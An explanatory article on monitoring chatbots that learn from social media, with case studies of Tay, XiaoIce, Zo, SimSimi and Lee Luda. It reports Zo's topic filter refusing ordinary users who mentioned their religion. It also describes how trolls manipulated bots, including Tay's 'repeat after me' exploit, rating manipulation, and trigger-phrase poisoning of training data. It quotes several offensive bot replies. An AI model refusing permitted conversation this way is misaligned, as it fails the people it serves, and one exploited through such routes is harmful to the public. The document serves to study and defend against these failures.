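# Real-time moderation and monitoring of chatbots that learn from social media

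## How a chatbot learns from social media and how its output is watched

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which is trained on a very large body of writing and produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Some also depend on what people post on social platforms. Their developers train them on public posts, adjust them according to users' ratings, let them search a platform while they compose an answer, or have them reply inside public threads. Here, *learning chatbot* means any deployed chatbot whose later replies depend on what users have said or on social media posts. Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI that answers users on X (formerly Twitter), is a prominent current example.

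This dependence keeps a bot up to date, but it also lets strangers influence its output. Some of them are *trolls*, who deliberately feed the system bad messages or false ratings. Testing before release offers only limited protection against them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, without the variety of real use, and that a model can respond differently to the same input. Developers therefore have to monitor the system while it runs.

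Wren, a hypothetical chatbot, answers anyone who tags it in a public thread. Last week a group of trolls began using the word "kettle" as a slur for immigrants, and one of them has just tagged Wren in a thread full of it. How many people see Wren use the slur, and for how long, depends on how Wren picks it up.

### Four routes into the bot

Social media posts influence a chatbot most directly through the thread it is replying to. A language model generates each reply using only its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its *context*, the text the software supplies for that reply. When somebody tags Wren, the software assembles the tagging post, the posts above it and the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions that precede every conversation. If six posts in a row use "kettle" as a slur for immigrants, a seventh similar post is a likely continuation, and the slur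 can appear in Wren's next reply seconds later. Wren still answers normally in other threads because its weights have not changed.

In a private chat, clearing the context undoes this. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes a /reset-ai command in Meta's messaging apps that deletes the AI's copy of the exchange and the context around it. Clearing the context is not enough in a public thread, because the software fetches the same posts again when the next person tags Wren there. The operator has to take the posts down or keep the bot out of the thread.

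Some bots also carry text from one conversation to the next. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta's research chatbot of that name did this. After a user's turn, the model wrote a short summary of anything worth keeping, and the software stored it as a note. A remark about a black cat, for example, became a one-line note that the speaker had one. Before a later reply, the model decided whether to consult the stored notes and, if so, selected one, which the software added to the context. If Wren worked this way and had stored a note containing the slur, the word could reappear in a later conversation. Someone would have to delete the stored note to prevent this, because clearing the current context would leave it in place.

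*Retrieval* means fetching posts or web pages at the moment of a request and giving them to the model to read. It extends the slur's reach to people who never saw the thread. X says in its help page on Grok that Grok can determine whether a question calls for a search of public posts. xAI's *X Search*, the documentation for developers who build applications on Grok, lists the functions available to the model: keyword search, search by meaning, a search for users, and a fetch of a single post together with its parent posts and replies. The model can call them several times before it answers.

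Suppose someone asks Wren what people think of a new immigration bill. The search returns the trolls' posts, perhaps near the top because so many users replied to them, and Wren repeats the word to a person who did nothing to provoke it. A bad post can have this effect as soon as the search engine has indexed it. xAI had a related problem in July 2025. When asked for its surname, Grok ran a search that picked up a viral meme about itself, according to a company statement that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. The company changed the system prompt.

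The other remedy is to change the search rule, which takes effect on the next request and needs no training. xAI's documentation lets a developer exclude up to 20 accounts or restrict a search to certain dates. Twenty accounts is not many once a slur has spread beyond the people who coined it. There is also a gap that matters for a bot like Wren: xAI notes that these limits apply to keyword and semantic searches but not to thread fetches, so posts that a developer has shut out of the search results can still come in with a thread. (The documentation concerns outside developers' applications. The rules behind Grok's own account on X may differ.)

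User ratings and saved conversations can change the model, while the thread and the search do not. Developers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then train the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In a *live update*, the system uses user data to change the model or its stored replies while the service runs, without a review step. In *batch retraining*, the developer trains the model at intervals on collected user data and can check both the data and the new model before release. The word "continual" can refer to either method. Shuster and colleagues used it to describe BlenderBot 3 and explained in a footnote that training would happen in successive large batches, with no online updating.

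If the trolls give a thumbs-up to every Wren reply that contains "kettle", live updates could make Wren use the word with other users the same day. With batch retraining, the ratings have no effect until the next model is released, so a reviewer has a chance to discard them first, but may well miss them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed on small models that a single user could plant false claims using only prompts and ratings. The retrained model then gave those claims to all users, while its scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Harmful feedback can also occur without a coordinated attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a logged conversation in which a user responded approvingly after getting a model to break its own rules. Training that treated this approval as a sign of a good reply would have reinforced the harmful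 one.

Deleting the records works if it happens before training. Afterwards the weights already reflect them, and the developer has to retrain without the bad data or go back to a model trained before it was added. X's help page says that deleted Grok conversations leave the company's systems within 30 days, unless they are kept for security or legal reasons, but it does not claim that deletion reverses past training. It adds that if a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or down on a conversation, that conversation becomes available for training. It also warns that the opt-out does not stop "a deployed model from learning as a result of its normal use", but does not explain whether this learning changes the weights or only data stored about the user, so outsiders can't infer from it that Grok performs live updates.

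Social media posts reach a chatbot most slowly through its training text. Before a model can converse, its developer trains it on a very large collection of documents, which commonly includes social media. BlenderBot 3's training text included Reddit discussions. X says that it may share public posts with xAI for training, along with data on how people engaged with them. *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025), from the Swiss data protection commissioner (FDPIC), covers the use of X users' data to train Grok and states that users can object. A post used for training does not affect the chatbot's output until the developer has trained and released a new model, which often takes months.

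Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a large amount of ordinary training text dilutes the effect of a few hundred malicious documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a count of the weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training text. Each planted document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It is uncertain how far this applies to Wren, because the planted documents were much longer than a typical post and taught the model to react to one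 rare phrase, which is a narrower change than making a slur part of its everyday vocabulary. Still, the result counts against relying on good posts to dilute the bad ones.

Damage of this kind is also hard to undo. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught an existing model to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued training it on clean text alone. The habit faded slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the bad examples. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, found similarly lasting damage without any attacker. Further training on junk posts, which were short, popular posts from X, weakened models' reasoning and made them more willing to follow harmful instructions, and clean training afterwards recovered only part of the loss. Deleting the original posts does not repair a model that has already trained on them. The reliable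 fix is to retrain from a clean starting point with the bad text removed. By the time a developer gathers posts for Wren's successor, Wren's own public replies are also a source of the slur, alongside the trolls' posts.

### The monitoring loop

Operators catch such faults, when they do, through a sequence of steps that begins before the bot has said anything.

They check the input first, usually with a *filter*, a word list or trained classifier that blocks, replaces or flags messages. (A classifier is a model that sorts messages into categories, such as abusive and acceptable.) For Wren, the input includes the tagging post, the rest of the thread and any search results. A word list catches none of it, because "kettle" is not on any list of slurs. This is a *miss*, a harmful message that a filter lets through. Adding "kettle" to the list would cause *false blocks*, acceptable messages that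 a filter stops, such as a question to Wren about how to descale a kettle. A classifier that considers the whole sentence can tell many of these uses apart, but making it stricter to reduce misses will usually cause some additional false blocks.

The system next checks the draft reply. This check is useful even when the input check is good, because a chatbot that has learned a slur can repeat it in answer to an innocent question. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the developer's own real-time checks, though for an AI assistant rather than a bot that posts in public threads. Several classifiers, themselves versions of the Claude model, run alongside a conversation, and each checks for one kind of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam, for example, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the reply. In a narrow set of cases,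 it stops the reply altogether. Anthropic names limiting enforcement on harmless content as one of the difficulties, but it publishes no rates of false blocks or misses there, so readers cannot judge how well the system balances the two.

An operator can learn little from a single bad reply, so the next step is to look for a pattern. For instance, Wren's replies containing "kettle" may have gone from ten a day to nine hundred, nearly all in threads about immigration. Anthropic describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries, which can expose campaigns whose individual messages look harmless. Its staff also compare account activity with normal usage and monitor social media and hacker forums. The first warning often comes from outsiders. A participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues complained that incident monitoring relies heavily on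 news coverage.

Someone then has to decide whether "kettle" is a slur in these posts or a joke about tea, and whether it is bad enough to silence the bot for everyone. These judgments are hard to automate, and the workshop discussions suggest that this step may be a weak point. One participant said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. These are practitioners' impressions, not measurements, but they come from a consultation with about 200 outside experts.

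Containing the fault means stopping the harmful output, whether or not anyone understands the cause yet. Wren's operator could block "kettle" outright and accept the false blocks for a day, switch off search, or pause the bot. The operator could also do a *rollback*, which returns the service to an earlier model, prompt or code version. A rollback is the right choice when a release introduced the fault. If last night's retraining taught Wren the slur, the previous model doesn't have it. A rollback helps much less when the slur is in a thread or in search results, because the older model will read the same posts.

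Repair removes the cause of a harmful output, which can take minutes for a stored memory or months for a training set. At Anthropic, staff who find harmful outputs can work with the training teams to change the reward models, which score replies during training, or adjust the system prompt of a model already in service. Once a repair passes testing, the operator can lift the emergency block on questions about kettles.

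### Three meanings of responsiveness

People may call a chatbot responsive because it replies quickly or because its operators correct it quickly when it goes wrong. They may also mean that it learns quickly, so that this morning's posts or ratings affect this afternoon's answers. These are separate qualities, and a design that improves one can worsen another. Holding each draft for an output check slows replies. Live updates speed up learning by skipping the review that might have caught trolls' ratings. Retrieval lets a bot use new posts without retraining, but the bot can then pick up new slurs as quickly as news.

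Two useful measures of correction speed both start when the fault starts. *Time to detection* runs until the developer knows of the fault, and *time to containment* runs until the harmful output stops. If Wren first posts the slur at 9:00, a moderator learns of it at 9:40 and an engineer pauses the bot at 10:10, detection took 40 minutes and containment 70. Containment time includes detection time, so a team that acts within minutes of an alert can still have a long containment time if the alert came late. Late detection also lengthened containment in a July 2025 fault, according to xAI's account, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). An update that made Grok echo extremist posts in threads went live at about 11 pm Pacific time, staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and the update had been running for 16 hours when the company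 disabled the bot.

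## Tay, XiaoIce and Zo: Microsoft's chatbots, 2014–2019

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. By the evening Tay was posting praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, roughly as long as the Grok fault lasted nine years later. Many of Tay's worst posts were sentences that users had dictated to it, and how much it learned from anyone that day remains unclear. Tay soon became the standard example of a chatbot that learned racism from the internet, but that description is at least partly wrong.

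Microsoft had some reason for optimism about Tay. Its chatbot XiaoIce had been running in China since 2014 and had some 40 million users there, according to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology that Peter Lee of Microsoft Research published two days after Tay's launch. Microsoft wanted to find out whether such a bot would also appeal to Americans. Tay's developers used mainly public data, which they had anonymised, cleaned and filtered, plus material from a staff that included improvisational comedians, according to a company description quoted by The Next Web.

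Microsoft said that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft takes bot ‘Tay’ offline after offensive remarks* (2016) described Tay as parroting comments and then forming its own statements from all its interactions. Neither account makes clear whether Tay learned through live updates or Microsoft was collecting conversations for later training. Only live updates would have let trolls change what Tay told other people on the first day.

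Lee wrote that his team had added a lot of filtering, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay under a range of conditions. The stated aim of the stress tests was to make talking to Tay a positive experience, rather than to find out what a hostile crowd could do with it. Lee also wrote that the team had prepared for many types of abuse, but he didn't describe the filters or the tests in enough detail for a reader to judge them.

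### Sixteen hours on Twitter

TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), from a Nigerian technology site, puts Tay's first post at 1:14 pm. If that is Lagos time, it was 8:14 am in New York. (Twitter's post numbers encode the time of posting, and the number of this post agrees.)

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the following hours on his weblog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. For several hours they sent Tay abuse more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by accident that if someone wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever that person dictated next. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan.

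Thomas gave no time zone for these events. He stamped some of his later notes with Pacific time. If he also used it here, the instructions appeared at 7:55 pm in New York. If he used Eastern time, they appeared there at 4:55 pm.

Microsoft's staff noticed Tay's offensive posts that evening and must have started deleting them before the morning of 24 March, when The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that the deletions began. TechCabal reproduces a post from a user who wanted Microsoft to leave the offending tweets up as a warning, and the post's ID number dates it to 10:50 pm Eastern on the 23rd. Tay signed off just after midnight, saying it needed sleep. Midnight in New York is a little under 16 hours after the first post, which matches the 16 hours that TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline* and other outlets reported. Midnight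 on the Pacific coast would be about 19 hours after the first post.

Tay's time to containment was therefore about 16 hours measured from its launch, when the command was presumably already in place. Measured from when the instructions were posted on 4chan, it was a little over four hours or a little over seven, depending on Thomas's time zone. Microsoft hasn't said when its staff found out, so outsiders can't work out the time to detection. The deletions show that staff knew by 10:50 pm, but the bot stayed online for more than an hour after that. In the meantime, they were removing individual posts from an account that averaged about a hundred new ones a minute.

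Tay made more than 96,000 posts in total, and eWeek found several offensive ones still up after the shutdown. Many of the deleted posts continued to circulate as screenshots, according to AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016).

Lee promised on 25 March that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent, but Tay was back five days later. Fortune (2016) described it posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Then the posts stopped and the account became private. Microsoft told CNBC that it had put Tay back online by accident during testing. The message reads like a stock reply to users who write too quickly, in which case a safeguard was producing the flood of posts. The episode also suggests that Microsoft had been testing its repairs on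 a system that could still post to the public account.

### Dictated, learned or already in the data

The right repair for Tay depended on where its offensive text came from. If users dictated it, Microsoft only had to remove the command that let them do so. Rolling back to the version launched that morning would not have helped, because it would have had the same command. If Tay learned the text from users during the day, Microsoft needed to discard the day's data and restore the morning's version. If the text came from the public data used to build Tay, the morning's version was already faulty, and the developers had to clean that data and rebuild the bot. Shutting Tay down stopped the text whatever its source, so it was the right first step for an operator that did not yet know the cause.

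Users dictated much of Tay's worst material. The Verge searched Tay's posts and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told the bot to repeat. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security weblog flyingpenguin, went further in *Repeat After Me*, claiming that almost all the objectionable posts among the tens of thousands he had analysed were dictated. He plausibly explained that so many people believed otherwise because trolls would dictate a sentence, wait for Tay to post it, and circulate a screenshot that left out the instruction.

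Ottenheimer published no count, however, and described the threads he shared as a small, non-random sample. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* was more cautious and attributed some, but not all, of the offensive posts to requests to repeat them.

Thomas first wrote that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system, where Tay could reuse them in later conversations. He publicly withdrew this claim after searching Tay's posts and finding no case of Tay reusing a dictated phrase on its own. That is weak evidence against learning, because Microsoft was deleting the most relevant posts from the account he was searching. He also acknowledged that he had no access to the code.

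The main evidence on the other side is a set of offensive posts that no user had dictated. In the best-known example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." A retrospective in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, treats this reply as a sign that Tay had internalised the trolls' language.

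Tay could evidently produce an offensive sentence without a user dictating it, but the words in this reply may have come from the data that Microsoft loaded before launch, which could easily have linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism. Thomas read the reply as an ordinary error by a program that joins related words without understanding the claim they make. The posts about feminism that The Verge collected also do not clearly show Tay moving steadily towards the trolls' opinions. Within 15 hours, Tay had called feminism a "cancer" and had also posted "i love feminism now".

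Microsoft could have determined from its logs whether Tay learned from trolls. If Tay did, some phrase missing from its original data should have appeared in replies to users who had never typed it, and only after trolls had typed it. Lee's account contains no such analysis.

Thomas quotes a developer whose own chatbot did seem to learn abuse. It turned racist a day or two after he switched it on, and he traced this in the logs to one particularly vitriolic user. He left it running to see whether other conversations would stop the racism. Some months later it was rarer but still appeared occasionally. The anecdote is anonymous and comes from an internet forum, but it is consistent with the slow fading that Souly and colleagues later found in a controlled experiment. Nobody has documented anything comparable in Tay.

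Microsoft's explanation changed over the first two days. In its first statement, on 24 March, the company suggested that Tay's learning was the cause, saying that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". In a later statement that day, reported in CIO's *Microsoft says it's making 'adjustments' to Tay chatbot after Internet 'abuse'*, it blamed a coordinated effort by users. By 25 March, Lee was describing a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, and he admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

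He did not name the vulnerability. Outsiders concluded that it was the "repeat after me" command, which fits his description well because it was a specific weakness that somebody found and shared that day.

Thomas thought that Lee's account let Microsoft off too lightly. He believed the command was a leftover rule, written by hand for developers, that ordinary quality control should have removed before launch. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) he traced it to ALICE, a free chatbot library whose rules go back to at least 2001. The match is looser than his title implies. When he typed "repeat after me" into a live version of ALICE, it returned only three dots, though a different command, "repeat this", produced an echo. Thomas's findings are not the "scientific proof" that Ottenheimer called them, but ALICE does show that echo rules were an old and well-known feature of chatbots.

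There had also been a public warning in 2015, when Gawker Media got a Coca-Cola bot, built to repost fans' messages, to repost passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*).

Outsiders also disputed Microsoft's claim about filtering. Business Insider thought Tay clearly had no word filters, and Spokane Public Radio (2016) observed that developers usually stop chatbots from repeating words such as "Hitler" or "genocide". But Thomas found a stock reply that deflected questions about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, so Tay had at least one filter. Although Microsoft had anticipated the subject, it failed to stop Tay from calling Zoë Quinn, a game developer and one of the campaign's main targets, a "whore". It is not publicly known whether the "repeat after me" command bypassed other filters or Tay had few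 others.

### Would human minders have saved Tay?

Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst whom Ingram quotes, thought the failure had been easy to avoid. Microsoft could have drawn up a list of banned words or narrowed the range of replies. It could also have had people moderate Tay by hand for the first few days, "even if that had meant slower responses."

Having people approve every post would have been demanding but possible. Tay's 96,000 posts in 16 hours averaged 6,000 an hour. At ten seconds per post, about 17 reviewers working without a break could have kept up with the average rate on Twitter. Busy periods would have required more, as would Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft could have paid for that for a few days. Reviewers who saw both sides of each exchange would have stopped nearly all of the dictated slurs. They would also have noticed dozens of strangers typing the same three words and told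 an engineer.

A much smaller team could have achieved a good part of this by watching the account, with the authority to pause it. If someone had spotted the command and switched Tay off half an hour after the instructions appeared on 4chan, that would have prevented between 21,000 and 40,000 posts, at the average rate. Most of those would have been harmless, but the rest would probably have included much of the material that made the news. The delay in noticing and deciding seems to have done Microsoft more harm than the lack of approval for every post.

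It is less clear that minders would have saved Tay beyond its first week. Blocking a reply does not remove the user's message from the data that Tay might learn from. If Tay did learn from conversations, the trolls' messages could still have affected its later replies, unless Microsoft had also discounted them, as Meta later tried to do with BlenderBot 3. Azhar was probably right about the first night, but his suggestion doesn't address this slower problem, which is what most people thought was happening to Tay.

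### XiaoIce's reply store

Microsoft openly reused XiaoIce's conversations with its users as a source of later replies. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the central store of paired messages and replies that the chatbot drew on. Microsoft's team first gathered pairs from social networks, public forums, bulletin boards and comments on news articles. After the launch in May 2014, the team added XiaoIce's conversations with its own users, which had produced more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. By the time of the paper, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations.

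Before a pair entered the store, the software rewrote the message so that it made sense on its own, for instance by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. It labelled the message and the reply for topic, emotion and opinion, and added available information about the speaker. It then kept only pairs whose reply was empathetic and suited XiaoIce's persona, an affectionate and reliable 18-year-old girl. The team also removed personal information, garbled code, spelling mistakes and inappropriate content.

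The persona test may have caught more abuse than its name suggests. The designers had based the persona on an analysis of millions of users, and had marked those whose conversations contained swearing or bullying as undesirable models. A crude insult was therefore unlikely to suit the persona, even if it contained no banned word.

When a user wrote to XiaoIce, the software searched the store for up to 400 possible replies. It could add up to 20 more from a neural network trained on the same pairs, and up to 400 sentences from public lectures and news articles. A ranking model scored all of these, and the software picked one at random from those that scored above a threshold. If none did, or if the user's message contained improper content, XiaoIce replied with a line that a person had written in advance, such as "let us talk about something else".

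A store like this makes some repairs easy. Had XiaoIce picked up Wren's slur, an operator could have searched for "kettle" and deleted the offending replies without retraining anything. The neural network is harder to correct because it has already trained on those pairs. The designers added the network because the store alone covered too few subjects. In one test, human judges gave the lowest of three ratings to 35% of replies from the store alone, 66.6% from the network alone, and 23.1% when the system used both. Most of the quality therefore still came from the store, which was easier to correct.

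That rating scale was a poor measure of safety, though. Replies likely to end the conversation got the lowest rating and those likely to drive it forward got the highest, with no separate rating for replies that were both engaging and offensive. The main protections against offensive replies were the cleaning of the store and the prewritten lines.

Zhou and colleagues don't report how often that cleaning missed bad pairs or blocked acceptable ones. They also don't say how often new pairs were added or whether a person reviewed any of them, so an outsider can't tell whether the additions count as live updates. Because the store took in XiaoIce's own conversations, a bad reply that slipped through once could return as part of a new pair.

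The designers also acknowledge that even a plain "Yes" can give offence in the wrong context. A filter that approves a "Yes" paired with one question can't check it against every similar question that will later trigger the same reply.

According to a post from Santa Clara University, some press coverage after Tay's failure called XiaoIce the nicer or kinder bot. This comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering, because the two bots also differed in audience, language and setting, and many of XiaoIce's conversations took place in chats that few outsiders saw. XiaoIce did have some public exposure, since people added it to 1.5 million chat groups within 72 hours of its launch and had published more than 6 million of their conversations with it by August 2015.

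In the summer of 2017, the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce from the messaging service QQ, along with BabyQ, a chatbot from another developer, Reuters reported that August. According to screenshots that users shared, XiaoIce told one of them that its "China dream" was to go to America, and BabyQ answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Tencent said that outside companies provided the bots and that the service would resume after adjustments.

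The reply about America contains no abuse, no personal information and nothing out of character for a cheerful teenager, so it could have passed every test that the designers describe. It was unacceptable because of local politics. The reply may well have come from the store, since XiaoIce's neural network was introduced only in the version released that month, but neither company has published its origin. The platform controlled access to the bot and contained the problem by removing it. Zhou and colleagues list QQ among XiaoIce's platforms but do not mention the removal.

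### Zo and blocking by topic

Microsoft released its next English-language chatbot, Zo, in December 2016 with a blunter safeguard, a filter on the input. If a message contained certain words connected with religion or politics, Zo declined to discuss the subject, often regardless of what the user meant. A troll therefore could not easily draw Zo into a discussion of the Holocaust by mentioning it.

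The filter affected ordinary users too. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, a journalist who chatted with Zo over the course of a year, reported in Quartz in 2018 that when she wrote that she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, Zo answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion. When she sent the same complaint without mentioning being Muslim, Zo replied with sympathy and asked what had happened. Mentions of Jews and the Middle East led to similar refusals, and for a time the name Iraq or Iran alone triggered one, even in a harmless message.

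These are false blocks, and one journalist's conversations can't show how common they were. But her paired messages differed only in the reference to religion, which is good evidence that the reference caused the blocks. She called the approach censorship without context, but accepted that even people can find it hard to tell a casual use of a word from a hostile one.

Her criticism is fair, but Microsoft's choice is also understandable. A slur in a public post can be in the newspapers the next day, whereas only one person sees a refusal in a private chat. After Tay, Microsoft had a strong reason to block too much. Overblocking mostly harms people who can't describe their own lives without using a blocked word.

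The blocking did not prevent every offensive remark about religion either. In July 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran "very violent" in reply to a question about health care. The question contained no religious terms for an input filter to catch, but checking the draft reply for the same terms would have stopped the reply. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that such replies were rare and that it had taken action to eliminate them. It withdrew Zo from one platform after another during 2019.

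## SimSimi and Lee Luda: replies taken from people's own messages

SimSimi and Lee Luda, two South Korean chatbots, answered users with sentences other people wrote. SimSimi's users taught it replies on purpose, while Luda's replies came from private messages whose writers had not knowingly agreed to let a chatbot repeat them.

Each bot picked its replies from a large store of sentences, much as XiaoIce did. Such a bot can't compose an insult, but it can repeat any insult in the store. An innocent sentence can also give offence in the wrong context, as XiaoIce's "Yes" did. For example, "I can't stand them" is harmless as an answer to a question about wasps but offensive as an answer to one about immigrants.

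If the operator deletes that sentence from the store, the bot loses the answer about wasps as well. Filtering the choice of reply is more precise, because the software can look at the message and the proposed reply together and block only the bad match, but it has to judge correctly every time. The operator can also restrict users who keep asking about immigrants until they get the answer they want, or who added the sentence to the store.

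### Teaching SimSimi

SimSimi is a chatbot, presented as a round yellow cartoon character, that has been running since 2002. According to The Next Web (2016), its software searches a database of responses and returns a random one. Users enter new sentences by hand, and the bot doesn't learn automatically from chats. Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, says that a user teaches the bot by typing a phrase and a response, which the bot may then give to other people who enter the phrase. SimSimi's Apple App Store listing claims that tens of millions of people have taught it every word it uses.

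Teaching a bot by hand keeps passing remarks from being stored by accident, as can happen when it learns from every conversation, but it also lets a troll write the bot's replies directly. If nobody checks taught replies before the bot uses them, each one is an unreviewed change to the live bot. Neither The Next Web nor Webwise mentions such a check.

In 2012 Thailand's culture ministry complained that SimSimi had learned to swear in Thai. PRI (2012) reported that the developer agreed to accept a list of Thai curse words and erase them from the bot's store. A word list suits this problem fairly well, because most curse words are unwelcome in any sentence. But the developer would also have to apply the list to new entries, because users could otherwise teach SimSimi the same words again.

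A worse problem emerged in Ireland in 2017. IBTimes UK's *What is SimSimi?* explains that the phrase that triggers a reply could be a person's name. Children could therefore teach the bot something cruel about a classmate, and anyone who typed the classmate's name would see it. A list of curse words offers little protection, because a reply such as "Nobody likes her" contains none and would be acceptable if it were about a soap opera character.

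Reporting the replies did not solve the problem either. One parent told TheJournal.ie (2017) that complaining "didn't delete all of the comments", and because SimSimi was anonymous, she couldn't find out who had written them. On 29 March the app became unavailable in the Republic of Ireland and began giving every user there the same message, but campaigners pointed out that children in Northern Ireland and the rest of the UK could still use it.

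SimSimi also had a setting that let users switch off "bad words". This is a reasonable way to protect users from language they would rather not read, but it does little for a student whom SimSimi has been taught to insult, because the classmates who look up her name choose their own settings.

A study presented in 2024 at LREC-COLING, a computational linguistics conference, analysed 6,254,261 utterance pairs from SimSimi and used the patterns of offensive language in them to design a detection model. The model uses *contrastive learning*, which represents each text as a point in a mathematical space. Training moves the points for related texts, such as two versions of the same message, closer together and moves the others apart. A classifier can then label a new message according to where its point falls.

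The researchers combined this with *random masking*, which hides randomly chosen parts of a text during training so that the model has to work without them. This should help with deliberate misspelling. If a troll writes "k3ttle" to get past a word list, a model trained on incomplete text can still use the rest of the message. It would presumably have more trouble if the misspelled word were the whole message. The researchers reported that the model outperformed earlier ones and was robust to such tricks.

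### Luda's twenty days online

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, released Lee Luda (sometimes spelled Iruda in English-language reports) on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and chatted like a friend. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, a Korea Times report by Lee, says that more than 750,000 people used it within three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021) gives a lower figure of about 400,000.

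Almost immediately, some men steered Luda into sexual conversations and shared advice online on how to do it. Users then posted screenshots of bigoted replies in which Luda said it "despised" gay people, said it would "rather die" than live with a disability, and called people in the #MeToo movement ignorant. Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that by 10 January people were also angry that Scatter Lab had used private conversations to build the bot, and a growing online campaign demanded Luda's suspension.

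Reports give both 11 and 12 January as the date of the suspension. DW says Scatter Lab announced it on 11 January, 19 days after launch. *S. Korean online chatbot suspended for hate speech*, an AFP story in The Star, says the company switched Luda off on Tuesday (12 January). Both can be right if the company announced the suspension on Monday and switched Luda off the next day, after 20 days online.

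Containment therefore took about 20 days, if the offensive sentences were in the store from the start. Tay was online for only 16 hours, but it posted in public. Luda's replies went to one person at a time, so most of the public saw only those that users shared.

According to AFP, Scatter Lab said it had tried and failed to prevent such remarks during a six-month trial before launch. The company therefore knew of the risk when it released Luda. It first responded to the complaints defensively, saying that Luda already had an algorithm to filter certain keywords and would improve with more training. According to DW, the company later conceded that filtering certain terms could not prevent every inappropriate conversation.

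When asked about lesbians, Luda gave one of its best-known replies: "I really hate them." A keyword filter on the reply would miss this, because the offence depends on what "them" refers to. A filter on the input could have blocked the word "lesbian", but it would also have shut out lesbians who mentioned their own lives, much as Zo shut out a user who mentioned being Muslim. To catch the reply without excluding those users, a filter has to check the question and answer together.

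### How many messages, and whose?

Press reports give widely different figures for the amount of data behind Luda. AFP reported 10 billion conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, and DW reported more than 10 billion messages. The Korea Times put it at 100 billion messages. Other reports mention 100 million.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, investigated and published more precise figures, which appear in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* and Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Scatter Lab had trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people, collected through two of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love. It then built a separate store of about 100 million sentences, all from women in their twenties, and Luda picked its replies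 from this store.

The figures of 10 billion and 100 million are both roughly right, but they describe different collections. The model learned how people converse from the larger one, and the words users saw came from the smaller one, which was about 1% as large. AFP's "conversations" should be "messages", since a conversation usually contains many messages.

The Korea Times figure of 100 billion is probably a mistake. Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million, so ten billion is "a hundred" of these units, and a writer working in English could easily turn that into 100 billion. The Korea Times figure would mean about 167,000 messages per person, while the regulator's total comes to about 15,700, which is plausible for people who text a partner every day.

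### Did users teach Luda to hate?

After Tay, many people readily believed that Luda had picked up its bigotry from the people who chatted with it. DW described the bot as "effectively hijacked by users", and the Korea Times reported that some users boasted of training it to talk about sex.

The regulator's findings suggest otherwise. If Luda could only send sentences from a store of KakaoTalk messages, "I really hate them" must already have been in the store, and a user couldn't have added it by typing it to Luda. A woman in her twenties had presumably once sent it to someone she knew, perhaps about something else. AFP likewise traced the offensive remarks to the database. When Luda returned in 2022, Scatter Lab said the bot would no longer use sentences written by humans and presented this as a safety improvement, which fits this explanation.

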